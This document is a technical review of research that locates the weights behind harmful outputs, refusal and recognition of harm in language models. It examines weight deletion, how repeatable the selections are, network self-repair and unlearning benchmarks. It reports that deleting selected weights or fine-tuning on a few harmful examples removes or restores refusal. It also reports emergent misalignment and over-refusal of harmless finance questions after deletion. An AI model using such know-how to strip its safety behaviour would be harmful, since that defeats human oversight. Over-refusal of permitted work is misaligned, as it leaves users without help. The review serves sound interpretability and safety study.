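Neuropsychologists have long inferred how the brain is organized from the effects of injuries. A patient who loses one ability and keeps another shows a dissociation, but the lost ability may simply be more fragile. A double dissociation is stronger evidence. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines it as a case where one injury impairs the first function and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. In the classic example, damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

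Orgad and colleagues looked for similar patterns in language models. After they deleted the weights for harmful responses, both models in the table could still identify harmful requests and generate explanations of why they were harmful. This suggests that producing harmful text and recognizing it use partly different weights, and that the deletion did not remove the models' information about the subject.

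The separation is imperfect. Llama mistook 32% of harmless requests for harmful ones, up from 2%. Qwen2.5-14B refused 91% of requests to judge whether something was harmful and 99% of requests to explain it, having refused almost none before. The researchers had to get around these refusals to measure the underlying abilities. The score for Qwen's explanations also fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on the five-point scale. Deleting the weights selected for *explaining* harm lowered it only slightly more, to 3.7, though the test conditions differed somewhat.

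A double dissociation would also require a set of weights whose deletion stops a model from recognizing harm but leaves it able to produce it. The researchers could not find one in Llama, because recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence all declined together. They report more success in Qwen2.5-14B, but their figures raise doubts. After the deletion, the model answered "no" whenever they asked whether a request was harmful, including when it was harmless, so it may have lost a tendency to answer "yes" rather than an ability to detect harm. Accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks, at least one of which consists of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51, a loss of more than half of the model's above-chance accuracy.

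Orgad and colleagues claim a double dissociation only between producing harmful responses and refusing. Deleting one set of weights reduced harmful responses and left refusal intact, while deleting another reduced refusals and left the models able to write harmful responses. But the two measures are linked, because a model that refuses fewer harmful requests will comply with more of them. The better evidence that the two behaviors depend on separate weights is that the first deletion still reduced harmful responses when refusal could play no part.

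Even a clear double dissociation would not prove that a model has a separate module for each behavior. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks, including artificial ones, without such modules. The same caution applies to the Atari chip that Jonas and Kording studied. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one kind of arithmetic, instead of running a whole game. By that reasoning, testing a model on a task that isolates one step of a harmful response would reveal more than grading the complete text.

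### What the overlap figures mean

If two methods find different weights for the same behavior, we can't say that either has found *the* weights it depends on. Orgad and colleagues ran into this problem with refusal. Deleting the weights selected by their standard procedure did not properly remove the behavior. They succeeded when they instead ranked weights for harmful responses and deleted those at the opposite end of the ranking, whose removal should make such responses more likely.

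Deleting other sets of weights does reduce refusal, so this failure shows that a score can miss weights that matter, even when researchers compute it on examples of the behavior they are studying. The success with the opposite end of the ranking supports using signed scores, since weights at the two ends had opposite effects, as the formula predicts.

Orgad and colleagues compared the set of weights they selected for refusal in Llama with a set about 2,600 times as large, chosen by the method of Wei and colleagues. Deleting either set reduced refusal, yet they report that the two overlap by only 0.02%. This looks like strong evidence that refusal has no unique location in the model.

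However, the 0.02% overlap could mean substantial agreement or almost none, depending on what it is a percentage of, which the paper does not specify. If it is the IoU, the measure used for the paper's other comparisons, the highest possible value is 1/2,600, or about 0.04%, because one set is 2,600 times as large as the other. An overlap of 0.02% would then mean that roughly half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. If the figure is instead a share of the smaller set, only one in 5,000 of that set's weights is also in the larger one. That would be far fewer than expected by chance, since the larger set covers 1–3% of the model and should contain about 1–3% of any random selection. Reporting the number of shared weights, the size of each set and the overlap expected by chance would settle the question.

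The sets for producing, refusing, recognizing and explaining harm also overlap little, with an IoU below 0.033 for every pair. Two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.033 share about 6% of their weights. An IoU near 0.033 would still be thousands of times higher than chance, since two random sets that each held 0.001% of a model's weights would have an expected IoU of about 0.000005. The sets for producing harm and for refusing cannot overlap at all, because they come from opposite ends of one ranking.

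A small overlap between the weights selected for two behaviors does not mean that the behaviors are independent, either. Deleting the weights selected for explaining harm made Llama less coherent across harm-related tasks. In Qwen2.5-14B, the same kind of deletion raised the harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51, perhaps because some of those weights help the model refuse. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a weight can contribute to a behavior indirectly without ranking near the top for it. Two behaviors can also use different weights at one step and the same weights at the next. To find out whether behaviors are independent, researchers have to delete the weights for one and test the other, as Orgad and colleagues did.

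### Harmless questions and recovery after fine-tuning

The most striking side effect appeared when Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions they had written about personal finance, a topic the standard benchmarks do not cover. Models also learn to refuse some requests on this topic, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of the harmless questions before the deletion and 70.1% after it, and its share of long answers fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models kept answering, but Qwen2.5-14B now opened 73.0% of its responses with an apology and Qwen2.5-32B 45.9%, though neither had apologized before.

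Orgad and colleagues see this as a predictable effect on topics close to those that models learn to refuse. It is also a failure of selectivity that the design of their procedure made likely. They computed the general scores on instructions that an earlier study had filtered to remove anything related to safety. A weight that helps a model answer sensitive but legitimate questions would probably not score high on that data, so the set difference was unlikely to exclude it from removal. Adding harmless questions on sensitive topics to the general data could help.

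Fine-tuning the altered models on just 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful responses. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the models everything those responses contained, so most of the knowledge must have survived the deletion. However, a second grader found that many of the restored responses had the right format but little substance, and so judged them less useful than those of intact models given the same fine-tuning.

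Because a little training restored the behavior, the deletion shows only that the model depended on the selected weights at the time they were removed. The training may have given those weights new values or changed other weights to compensate.

Orgad and colleagues also deleted weights before fine-tuning, to study emergent misalignment. This is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice, such as medical, to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. When they deleted weights selected using the bad advice and then fine-tuned the model, misalignment on other subjects fell. Matched random deletions had no such effect. The altered models still gave bad advice in the narrow domain about as readily as unaltered ones, so a failure to learn from the fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop. Deleting the weights selected for harmful responses instead reduced the misalignment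 only occasionally, which suggests that harmful responses and emergent misalignment depend on partly different weights.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights are necessary for harmful responses but not sufficient. If they keep only these weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapses, as it would if they kept any other 0.001% of the weights. They state that the full mechanism must include general language abilities that many other tasks use. Their evidence supports the claim that removing the selected weights greatly weakens the behavior in these models and leaves most other tested abilities intact. It doesn't show that the weights store harmful responses, and in Llama the removal also affects responses on sensitive but harmless topics.

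### Harder comparisons than a random set

A stricter random control would match the number of deleted weights in each row as well as in each matrix. Orgad and colleagues deliberately did not match rows, because they regard a weight's row as part of what the score is meant to identify. But without that match, as with a shuffle within each matrix, the score may have picked out whole units rather than individual weights. For example, if 40 of the deleted weights fed the same unit, the stricter control would delete 40 other inputs to that unit. If that reduced harmful responses just as much, the choice of individual weights within the unit would not matter.

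Controls can also be matched on general damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that a deletion had also severely harmed its models' command of language. It recommends deleting different weights while holding the overall loss of language ability constant, and varying the size of the deletion. In Llama, B-TAP raised perplexity on ordinary text from 6.8 to 7.1. A researcher could delete more and more random weights until perplexity also reached 7.1, then test for harmful responses. If the harmful-response score stayed near the intact model's 0.67, general damage could not explain the fall to 0.35 under B-TAP. If the score dropped to 0.4, general damage would explain most of that fall.

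*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) uses a similar comparison in a search for small groups of units whose removal makes a model collapse. It removes more and more randomly chosen units until the damage is comparable, and reports how many that takes. It also removes the units with the largest weights to check whether weight size alone explains the collapse.

Researchers can also match how far a deletion pushes the network from its normal state. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selected units that are active mainly in one language and moved their activations to the average for other languages. As a control, it moved random units in the same layers equally far, relative to their normal variation. The random shift had about 1% of the effect and did the same small damage to the target language as to the others. This control is more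 informative than matching only the number of units, because it rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have had the same result.

Sets that score high for other behaviors may be the hardest control to beat, since they contain weights that matter for something. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison using the top 0.1% of units for several kinds of task in Qwen2.5-32B. Replacing the activations of units selected for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points when the units were selected for other kinds of task.

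Orgad and colleagues' cross-tests allow a similar comparison, with mixed results. In Qwen2.5-14B, deleting the weights selected for harmful responses lowered the harmfulness score from 0.17 to zero, while deleting those selected for recognizing harm lowered it to 0.07. Some of the effect is therefore not specific to the first set, but the intact model scored so low on this test that it was hard to distinguish the effects of the two sets.

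### Zeroing and compensation

Deleting weights can mislead even when the comparison set is good. A later layer may receive a combination of inputs that no real text would produce, and its errors will make the deleted weights look more important than they were. Or other parts of the network may make up for the loss, which makes the deleted weights look less important.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a seven-billion-weight model compensated for removed attention layers when completing factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance: how strongly its own output favored the model's chosen word, and how far support for that word fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. The second measure was smaller for most prompts and layers. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large,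 because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, and some feed-forward blocks that normally reduced support for the chosen word reduced it less.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the second kind of reaction. The model completes sentences in which the right answer is one of two names, and three attention heads copy that name to the output. The paper removed these heads and measured how later parts of the model responded. Two heads that normally suppress the copied name accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they suppress the name less when it is copied less strongly.

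Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

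Part of this is arithmetic, because a model divides its final activations by their overall size before turning them into a prediction. Suppose all the parts together add 10 to the right word's score, and one part supplies 2. If removing that part also shrinks the overall size of the activations by 10%, the total falls to about 8.9 instead of 8, and the part seems to have contributed only 1.1 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of an attention head's contribution on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero changes the overall size most, so they advise either avoiding this or holding the divisor fixed. Replacing the output with an average or with its value on another input disturbs the network less.

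Those experiments removed the whole output of a head or layer. Deleting a few scattered weights changes each output less, so it may cause a smaller reaction, although the super weights are exceptions. One possible check is to replace the weights with an average instead of zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that using the average of the whole matrix gave results similar to zeroing, but this is a weak check because the average weight is close to zero.

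Deleting one group of weights at a time can lead a researcher to conclude that a behavior does not depend on that group when it does. An experiment by Orgad and colleagues shows this, although they did not measure compensation. When they deleted only the selected weights in the first 24 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, the harmfulness score was 0.70, and when they deleted only those in the last 24 layers, it was 0.63. The intact model had scored 0.64 in a similar test on other requests, so neither deletion seems to have had much effect. Deleting both groups together lowered the score to 0.13.

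## Repeating the identification with different data

Most deletion experiments test a set of weights that researchers selected using a single sample of examples. If refusal depends on particular weights, another sample of refusals should lead to much the same set. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) call this convergent identifiability. They tested four published methods for locating safety-related weights and found low to moderate agreement at best between the sets identified from different samples.

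### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues followed the procedure of Wei and colleagues for SNIP and Wanda. They built ten datasets of 128 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal. One dataset came from the collection Wei and colleagues had used, and the other nine came from a second collection. With each dataset, they selected between 1% and 9% of the weights in every matrix, then divided the number of weights shared by all ten selections by the number that appeared in any of them. They did this for four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 13 billion weights each.

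Two of the other methods select larger or different parts. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a matrix. NLSR leaves the model's own weights fixed, trains small add-on matrices for safety, and selects their largest entries. For the last column of the table, the researchers removed everything the same method also selected on ordinary instructions.

| Method | What it selects | IoU across ten datasets | IoU after removing general selections |
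|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of add-on matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues take the drop in the last column as a sign that safety and general ability share weights. The drop also shows that much of the original overlap came from weights that matter for any text. Suppose two sets of 100 weights have 60 in common, which is an IoU of 0.43. If 40 of those 60 also score high on ordinary text, removing them leaves two sets of 60 with 20 in common, and the IoU falls to 0.20.

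The overlap would probably have been even lower if they had repeated the whole procedure, because a second team would draw its own sample of ordinary instructions. They used the same sample for all ten subtractions.

NLSR's lowest figure, 0.01 for Mistral-7B, may have nothing to do with safety. The method trains pairs of matrices whose product is the change to the model, and many different pairs have the same product. Separate training runs can therefore make nearly the same change through different entries in those matrices.

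The fourth method, SafeLayer, selects a run of consecutive layers in two steps. The first step compares a model's activations on two harmless requests, and then on a harmless and a harmful one. In the middle layers, the activations begin to differ more for the second pair than for the first. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with all ten of their datasets.

They could not reproduce the second step, which is meant to find the exact boundaries. It scales the weights of some layers up or down and counts the model's refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The original code for recognizing refusals was not available, so they tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human. Neither gave the published number of refusals for Llama 2, even with no scaling. With two other sets of questions, refusals in Llama 2 peaked at several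 different layers, between the 16th and the 29th. They therefore reproduced only the rough location.

### Reading an overlap figure

An IoU means little without the value expected by chance. If two random sets each contain a fraction *q* of the weights, they share q² of the weights and together cover 2q − q², so their expected IoU is about q/(2 − q). *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), which compares pruned networks, gives the same formula in terms of sparsity. This chance IoU is 0.005 for two 1% sets, 0.047 for two 9% sets and 0.33 for two 50% sets.

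If ten sets each contain a random 1% of seven billion weights, the chance that even one weight appears in all ten is less than one in ten billion. The SNIP figures are therefore far above chance, but far below 1.

A ten-way IoU is also lower than the IoU of a typical pair, because adding a set can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. Suppose a method always selects the same 70 weights and draws another 30 at random from 90 borderline ones. Two such sets would have an IoU of about 0.67. Ten sets would have an IoU of about 0.44, because nearly every borderline weight would appear in at least one set and almost none would appear in all ten.

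Li and colleagues write that an ideal method would have an IoU of exactly 1. That standard is too strict, because the method in the example finds a stable core that makes up 70% of every set, yet its ten-way IoU is similar to the best SNIP results.

For Llama-2-7B-chat, the top 1% of weights by SNIP score had a ten-way IoU of 0.29. If the ten sets were the same size, between 31% and 80% of each set belonged to all ten. The share is 31% if the remaining weights were each in nine sets, and 80% if they were each in only one. For Wanda, with an IoU of 0.57, the range is 60% to 93%. Knowing the average overlap between pairs of sets would narrow these ranges.

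Larger selections overlapped more. For the same model, SNIP's IoU rose from 0.29 at 1% to 0.42 at 9%, and the overlap expected by chance is far too small to explain the rise. Much smaller selections, such as the 0.001% of weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted, may therefore be even less repeatable, but Li and colleagues did not test any that small.

One way to account for chance is to divide the observed overlap by the overlap expected by chance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this for the connections that matter in four language tasks. On a task about completing code documentation, the median IoU between training runs was 0.76, or 45 times the chance level. On a task about choosing between two names, the median was 0.53, but that was 205 times the chance level because the selected sets covered a smaller share of the network.

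Another way is to rescale the overlap so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses such an index to check which medical variables a model selects. For two sets of *k* items out of *d*, with *r* in common, the index is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Two sets of equal size that share 60% of their weights have an IoU of 0.43, whatever that size is. The index is 0.60 if each set contains 1% of the model's weights, because almost none of the overlap would be expected by chance, but only 0.20 if each contains half of them.

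Statistical significance is a much weaker standard. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compares the overlap between pruned networks with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many items two random draws share. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, two random 1% sets would share about 1,680 weights, with a standard deviation of about 40. An overlap of 1,800 would be highly significant, even though the two sets would share only 1.1% of their weights.

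### Stability without validity

Overlap well above chance doesn't show that the selected weights are related to refusal. Ranking weights by magnitude uses no data, so its IoU would be exactly 1 across any ten datasets. A super weight would also be selected in every repetition if it scored high on all text. Repeatability is useful evidence only if the method could have selected different weights for another behavior.

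The data affect Wanda's scores only through the input norms, so sampling noise has fewer ways to change Wanda's ranking than SNIP's. This may partly explain why Wanda's sets overlapped more than SNIP's.

The subtraction results support this explanation. With all cutoffs at 1%, subtracting the general weights lowered Wanda's IoU for Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.57 to 0.31 and SNIP's from 0.29 to 0.20. Wanda's lead shrank from 0.28 to 0.11, so much of it came from weights that also score high on ordinary text.

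A direct test would run the same procedure on an unrelated behavior. Suppose two samples of refusals produce Wanda sets with an IoU of 0.70. If a sample of cooking recipes produces a set whose IoU with the refusal sets is 0.65, almost all the repeatability has nothing to do with refusal. If that IoU is 0.10, the selection depends strongly on the behavior. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison, but Orgad and colleagues made a similar one between harmful responses and trivia.

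### How calibration data changes a pruned model

Research on pruning offers some indirect evidence about repeatability. Sun and colleagues drew five calibration samples and used each to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B with Wanda. The perplexity of the pruned models averaged 7.25, with a standard deviation of 0.01. *PALS* (2026), which describes another pruning method based on activations, cites this result to argue that its own scores are probably stable, but says that nobody has tested their stability directly.

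Perplexity can stay stable while the selection changes, because quite different selections can work equally well. Random pruning gave many examples of this. The five samples differed only by random seed, so the result does not cover other kinds of text.

The results vary more when researchers change the kind of text. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, pruned half of Llama-3-8B's weights using calibration text in seven languages. With Wanda, perplexity on Arabic text was 26.3 after calibration on Arabic and 39.1 after calibration on English. The difference was smaller on English text, where perplexity was 15.9 after calibration on Arabic and 14.5 after calibration on English.

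They also compared which weights SparseGPT removed, and found that agreement differed between matrices, which a single IoU for the whole model would hide. In the first layer, the weights removed from the attention query, key and value matrices had an IoU above 0.95 across German, English and Chinese. Agreement was lower for the matrices that write the results of attention and feed-forward blocks back into the token's activations.

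SparseGPT is generally more sensitive than Wanda to the source of the calibration data. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) offers a plausible reason. SparseGPT uses the data both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the ones that remain, while Wanda uses them only to choose. If changing the calibration data has little effect on a Wanda-pruned model, the reason may therefore be that Wanda makes limited use of the data.

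A task can also seem insensitive to calibration data because the pruned models can't do it. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that calibration data strongly affect sentiment classification but hardly affect tasks that compare meanings. One of these comparison tasks asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and accuracy on it was between 49.8% and 50.3% for every calibration set. Guessing would score 50%, so the pruned models could not do this task with any of the sets.

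### Similar data and similar weights

Li and colleagues also tested whether more similar datasets lead to more similar selections of weights. They built five datasets, one each on cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. For each pair of datasets, they measured how similar the requests were in meaning and how much the selected weights overlapped. The correlation between these two measures was between 0.51 and 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda.

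Five datasets make only ten pairs, so these correlations are uncertain. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, they were not statistically significant (p-values of 0.10 to 0.13). For Wanda, the p-values were about 0.01, but ordinary p-values can overstate the evidence here because the pairs are not independent, with each dataset appearing in four of the ten.

An experiment with SafeNeuron also suggests that the selection depends on the source of the data. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection and had almost the same average meaning, while the tenth came from the original SafeNeuron study. In Llama-3-8B, after subtracting the general selections, adding the last of the nine similar datasets lowered the IoU by only 3.3%. Adding the tenth dataset last instead lowered it by 23.7%. The final IoU is the same in either order, but a researcher using only the nine similar datasets might have concluded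 that the selection had settled.

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) recommends that researchers publish their calibration data and evaluate pruned models with several calibration sets. For localization, those sets should come from different sources, because samples from one source may share the same peculiarities.

### Why the selections might disagree

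Li and colleagues suggest that safety may be spread across the model in a way that depends on the input, that a safety region may exist without a sharp boundary, or that other parts of the model may compensate when a region is frozen. They did not delete any of the weights they compared, so they cannot tell from their results which of these is right. They present the study as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are and do not claim that they are useless.

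Four explanations seem most important for SNIP and Wanda.

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Scores near the cutoff are noisy | With more examples from each source, most of the disagreement disappears |
| Weights can substitute for each other | Deleting either source's set alone does little, but deleting both stops refusals |
| One label covers several behaviors | Deleting a source's set mainly stops refusals of that source's requests |
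| Refusal has no fixed region | No set reduces refusals more than control sets that do equal general damage |

To separate them, researchers could start with two very different sources, such as refusals about cybercrime and refusals about drugs. They would first add examples until two samples from the same source led to nearly the same set of weights. Then they would test both kinds of refusal after deleting each source's set, both sets together, and only the weights the sets share. If deleting only the shared weights stopped both kinds of refusal, refusal would have a stable core of weights, and the other weights identified would vary with the source.

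Adding examples can only test for noise in the scores. With enough examples from one source, every score approaches a fixed value, so repeated selections would eventually match even if refusal were spread evenly through the model. The deletions are needed to explain any disagreement that remains between sources.

Noise probably explains some of the disagreement. *PLATON* (2022) reports that scores based on a weight times its gradient vary greatly from one small batch of data to the next. It averages the scores over time and raises them for weights whose scores are still uncertain, so that these weights are not pruned because of one unlucky batch. Li and colleagues averaged over 128 examples, but the refusals were short, so each example contributed few tokens.

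Some researchers now repeat the selection on resampled data and keep only what is selected consistently. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) does this by fitting a simple classifier to each new training sample, and it also requires that the units it keeps always point toward harmful requests. This reduces noise, but with Wanda the same filter would also favor large weights on inputs that are always active, so the comparison with an unrelated behavior would still be necessary.

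Some evidence suggests that parts of a model can substitute for each other. *NeST* (2026) selected units in Llama-3.2-1B that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and found that they fell into groups with similar activations. During safety training, the units' gradients were also more similar within a group than between groups. If two data samples identify different units from the same group, the IoU counts this as a disagreement even though the units may do the same job. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010), a survey of similar problems in choosing genes that predict disease, lists one measure of agreement that accounts for correlations between the selected items.

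*SafeNexus* (2026) tested a shared core in models that accept several kinds of input. It selected units for safety separately for each kind and kept only those in every selection. Disabling these units made the models much easier to attack than disabling the same number of random units. A random set is an easy comparison to beat, but the result suggests that selections can differ somewhat and still share units that matter for safety.

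Orgad and colleagues found transfer between types of harm, which also makes it less likely that the behaviors are entirely separate, although the transfer concerned complying with harmful requests, not refusing them. If their refusal set really hardly overlaps with the one Wei and colleagues found, that would fit refusal needing several groups of weights at once, so that removing any one of them disrupts it.

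### Shared directions in weight space

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for overlap between directions in weight space rather than between individual weights. A direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once, so two changes to a model can share a direction even if no single weight stands out. They compared the main directions of three changes: the original safety and helpfulness training, later fine-tuning on harmful answers, and later fine-tuning on math.

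Their overlap measure is 0 if two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if they span the same space. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space have an expected overlap of about 0.05.

If safety had its own directions, the original training and the harmful fine-tuning should overlap most, because one strengthens refusal and the other weakens it. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and math fine-tuning overlapped most. When the researchers repeated the comparison with models they had trained only for safety, the safety training overlapped most with the math fine-tuning.

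The first result may reflect a shared starting point rather than safety. Both fine-tuning runs started from the same finished model, which alone could make their changes similar, while the original training started from an earlier model and used different data and methods. This does not explain the second result, where the closest pair did not share a starting point.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models' activations, where two collections of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with a collection of math problems. This agrees with the large drop that Li and colleagues saw after subtracting general weights.

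Neither study rules out that refusal depends on a small group of weights that are not necessary for other abilities. A few weights that safety training changed only slightly could still be necessary for refusal, and they would hardly affect the main directions.

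## Testing scores on models where the location is known

Researchers can rerun a selection on fresh data to show that it is repeatable, and delete the selected weights to show that the model needs them. To show that a method finds where a model stores something, they also need to know the true location, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) explain in *LACUNA* that checking a method against a second, trusted method is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong. Suppose SNIP and Wanda each select 1% of a model's weights for refusal, and the two sets have an IoU of 0.4, eighty times the level expected by chance. Both scores multiply something by the size of the weight, so they might agree only because both favor large weights. If they disagreed, the comparison would not show which one was wrong.

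Researchers can know where a model stores information by choosing the location before the model learns it. They pick some weights, train the model on new facts while letting only the chosen weights change, and then test whether a localization method can find those weights.

### New sentences in a few known units

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built an early test of this kind. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four language models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% or 0.1% of the units in its feed-forward blocks at random. They trained only the weights that carry those units' outputs, until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. They then used each localization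 method to select a fixed percentage of the units in every layer, and scored it by recall, the share of the randomly picked units that it selected.

All five methods tested did far better than random guessing. The best, Hard Concrete, found more than 80% of the units that stored the sentence in three of the four models, when those units made up 0.1% of the total and the method selected 0.5%. But because it selected five times as many units as stored the sentence, at least 80% of its selections were wrong.

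They also tested the methods on text that models had memorized in ordinary training, such as famous quotations and postal addresses. Where the models store this text is unknown, so they switched off the units each method identified and measured how much of the text the model could still predict. The table shows the results for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, with 0.5% of the units switched off.

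| Method | How it ranks units | Accuracy lost on the target text (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorized texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learned mask | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | Learned mask | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out | Effect of switching off each unit alone | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients collected as the unit's activation rises from zero to its actual value | 40.8 | 3.4 |
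| Activations | Size of the activation times size of the unit's output weights | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Chang and colleagues report that the two methods they adapted from pruning, Hard Concrete and Slimming, did best on both tests. Both methods use optimization to learn a mask over many units at once. Their success is therefore not evidence for one-pass scores such as SNIP and Wanda, which the study did not include.

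The other three methods are closer to those scores. The Activations method, which came last of the five, is nearly a Wanda score for a whole unit. Integrated gradients resembles SNIP but uses the slope at many points, which should reduce the error from extrapolating a single slope to zero.

Zero-Out is the most revealing comparison because it directly measures the effect of removing each unit, while SNIP only estimates the effect of removing each weight. It still did worse than the learned masks. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing units one at a time does not reliably predict the effect of removing many together. Interactions cause the same problem for single-weight scores.

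The methods that erased the target text best also tended to do more damage elsewhere. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the units selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target text and 14.7 points on the other texts. For integrated gradients, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points. In GPT2-XL, switching off the units selected for one postal address also erased other addresses. The method may have failed to find the units specific to that address, or the model may use the same units for many addresses, and this test doesn't show which. The injection test avoids that problem, but only for facts that someone has inserted into the model.

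### Personal details in a scattered 5% of the weights

LACUNA applies the same idea to single weights and to a larger body of information. It tests unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it no longer outputs certain information. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods change the weights that hold the information or only stop the model from outputting it.

The researchers started with two partly trained OLMo models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion, and continued training them on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. The profiles include email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings,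 the normalization layers and the last two blocks. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change every weight.

The training left general ability almost intact. Neither model memorized the profiles well enough to be useful with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, and 5% was the smallest share the researchers tried that worked. They then selected people whose details the models could recite. Three of the groups supplied people to forget and the other three supplied people to remember, so the target for unlearning was the first three groups' combined 15% of the eligible weights.

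To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how unlearning had changed it. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random weight from the target has a higher score than a random weight from outside it. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the changes, such as by their size or by whether they reversed what the model had learned, and reported the highest AUC for each unlearning method.

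They tested three unlearning methods and an "oracle" that could change only the target weights. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns give the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

| Method | Where it can make changes | AUC | People to forget | People to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | One matrix in each of five early and middle layers | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
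| MemFlex | Parts of the model selected by their gradients | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | Throughout the model | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Oracle | Only the target weights | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

The results were much the same for the other details and the larger model. None of the three unlearning methods had an AUC above 0.516, and the oracle's was always between 0.910 and 0.915. The oracle's AUC is high by design, since it could not change any other weights, so its unlearning results are more informative. In the larger model, SimNPO also stopped nearly all recall of the email addresses, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the oracle.

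### What an AUC near 0.5 means

LACUNA tests where unlearning updates land and does not directly test importance scores. SimNPO does not try to locate anything before updating, so these results don't show how SNIP or Wanda would do. But Boglioni and colleagues released the models and the list of weights used for each group, so other researchers could score the weights on questions about the people the model is meant to forget and compute the AUC of that ranking.

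The AUC could mislead because it covers the whole ranking, while localization uses only the top. Suppose a score put 1% of the target weights above everything else in the model and ranked the rest of the target no better than chance. Its AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505, barely better than chance, even though the top 0.15% of its ranking would consist entirely of target weights. It would be better to also report the share of the top 1% or 0.1% that lies in the target, which would be 15% by chance.

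Two of the low results in the table were also nearly inevitable. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or modules, but the target weights are scattered at random, so every eligible matrix contains about the same share of them. Boglioni and colleagues found that the two methods were no more precise within the parts they had chosen.

A more basic problem is that the list of target weights records where the model *learned* the email addresses, while an importance score estimates which weights the model *needs* to recite them. An accurate score would give a high rank to a super weight, a single weight the model needs to produce any coherent text. The test would count this as a mistake because the super weight isn't on the list. Researchers would therefore have to take a set difference, removing the weights that also score high for the people to remember. Even then, the test would only show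 how well the score finds where the addresses are stored, and wouldn't show whether the model needs those weights to recite them.

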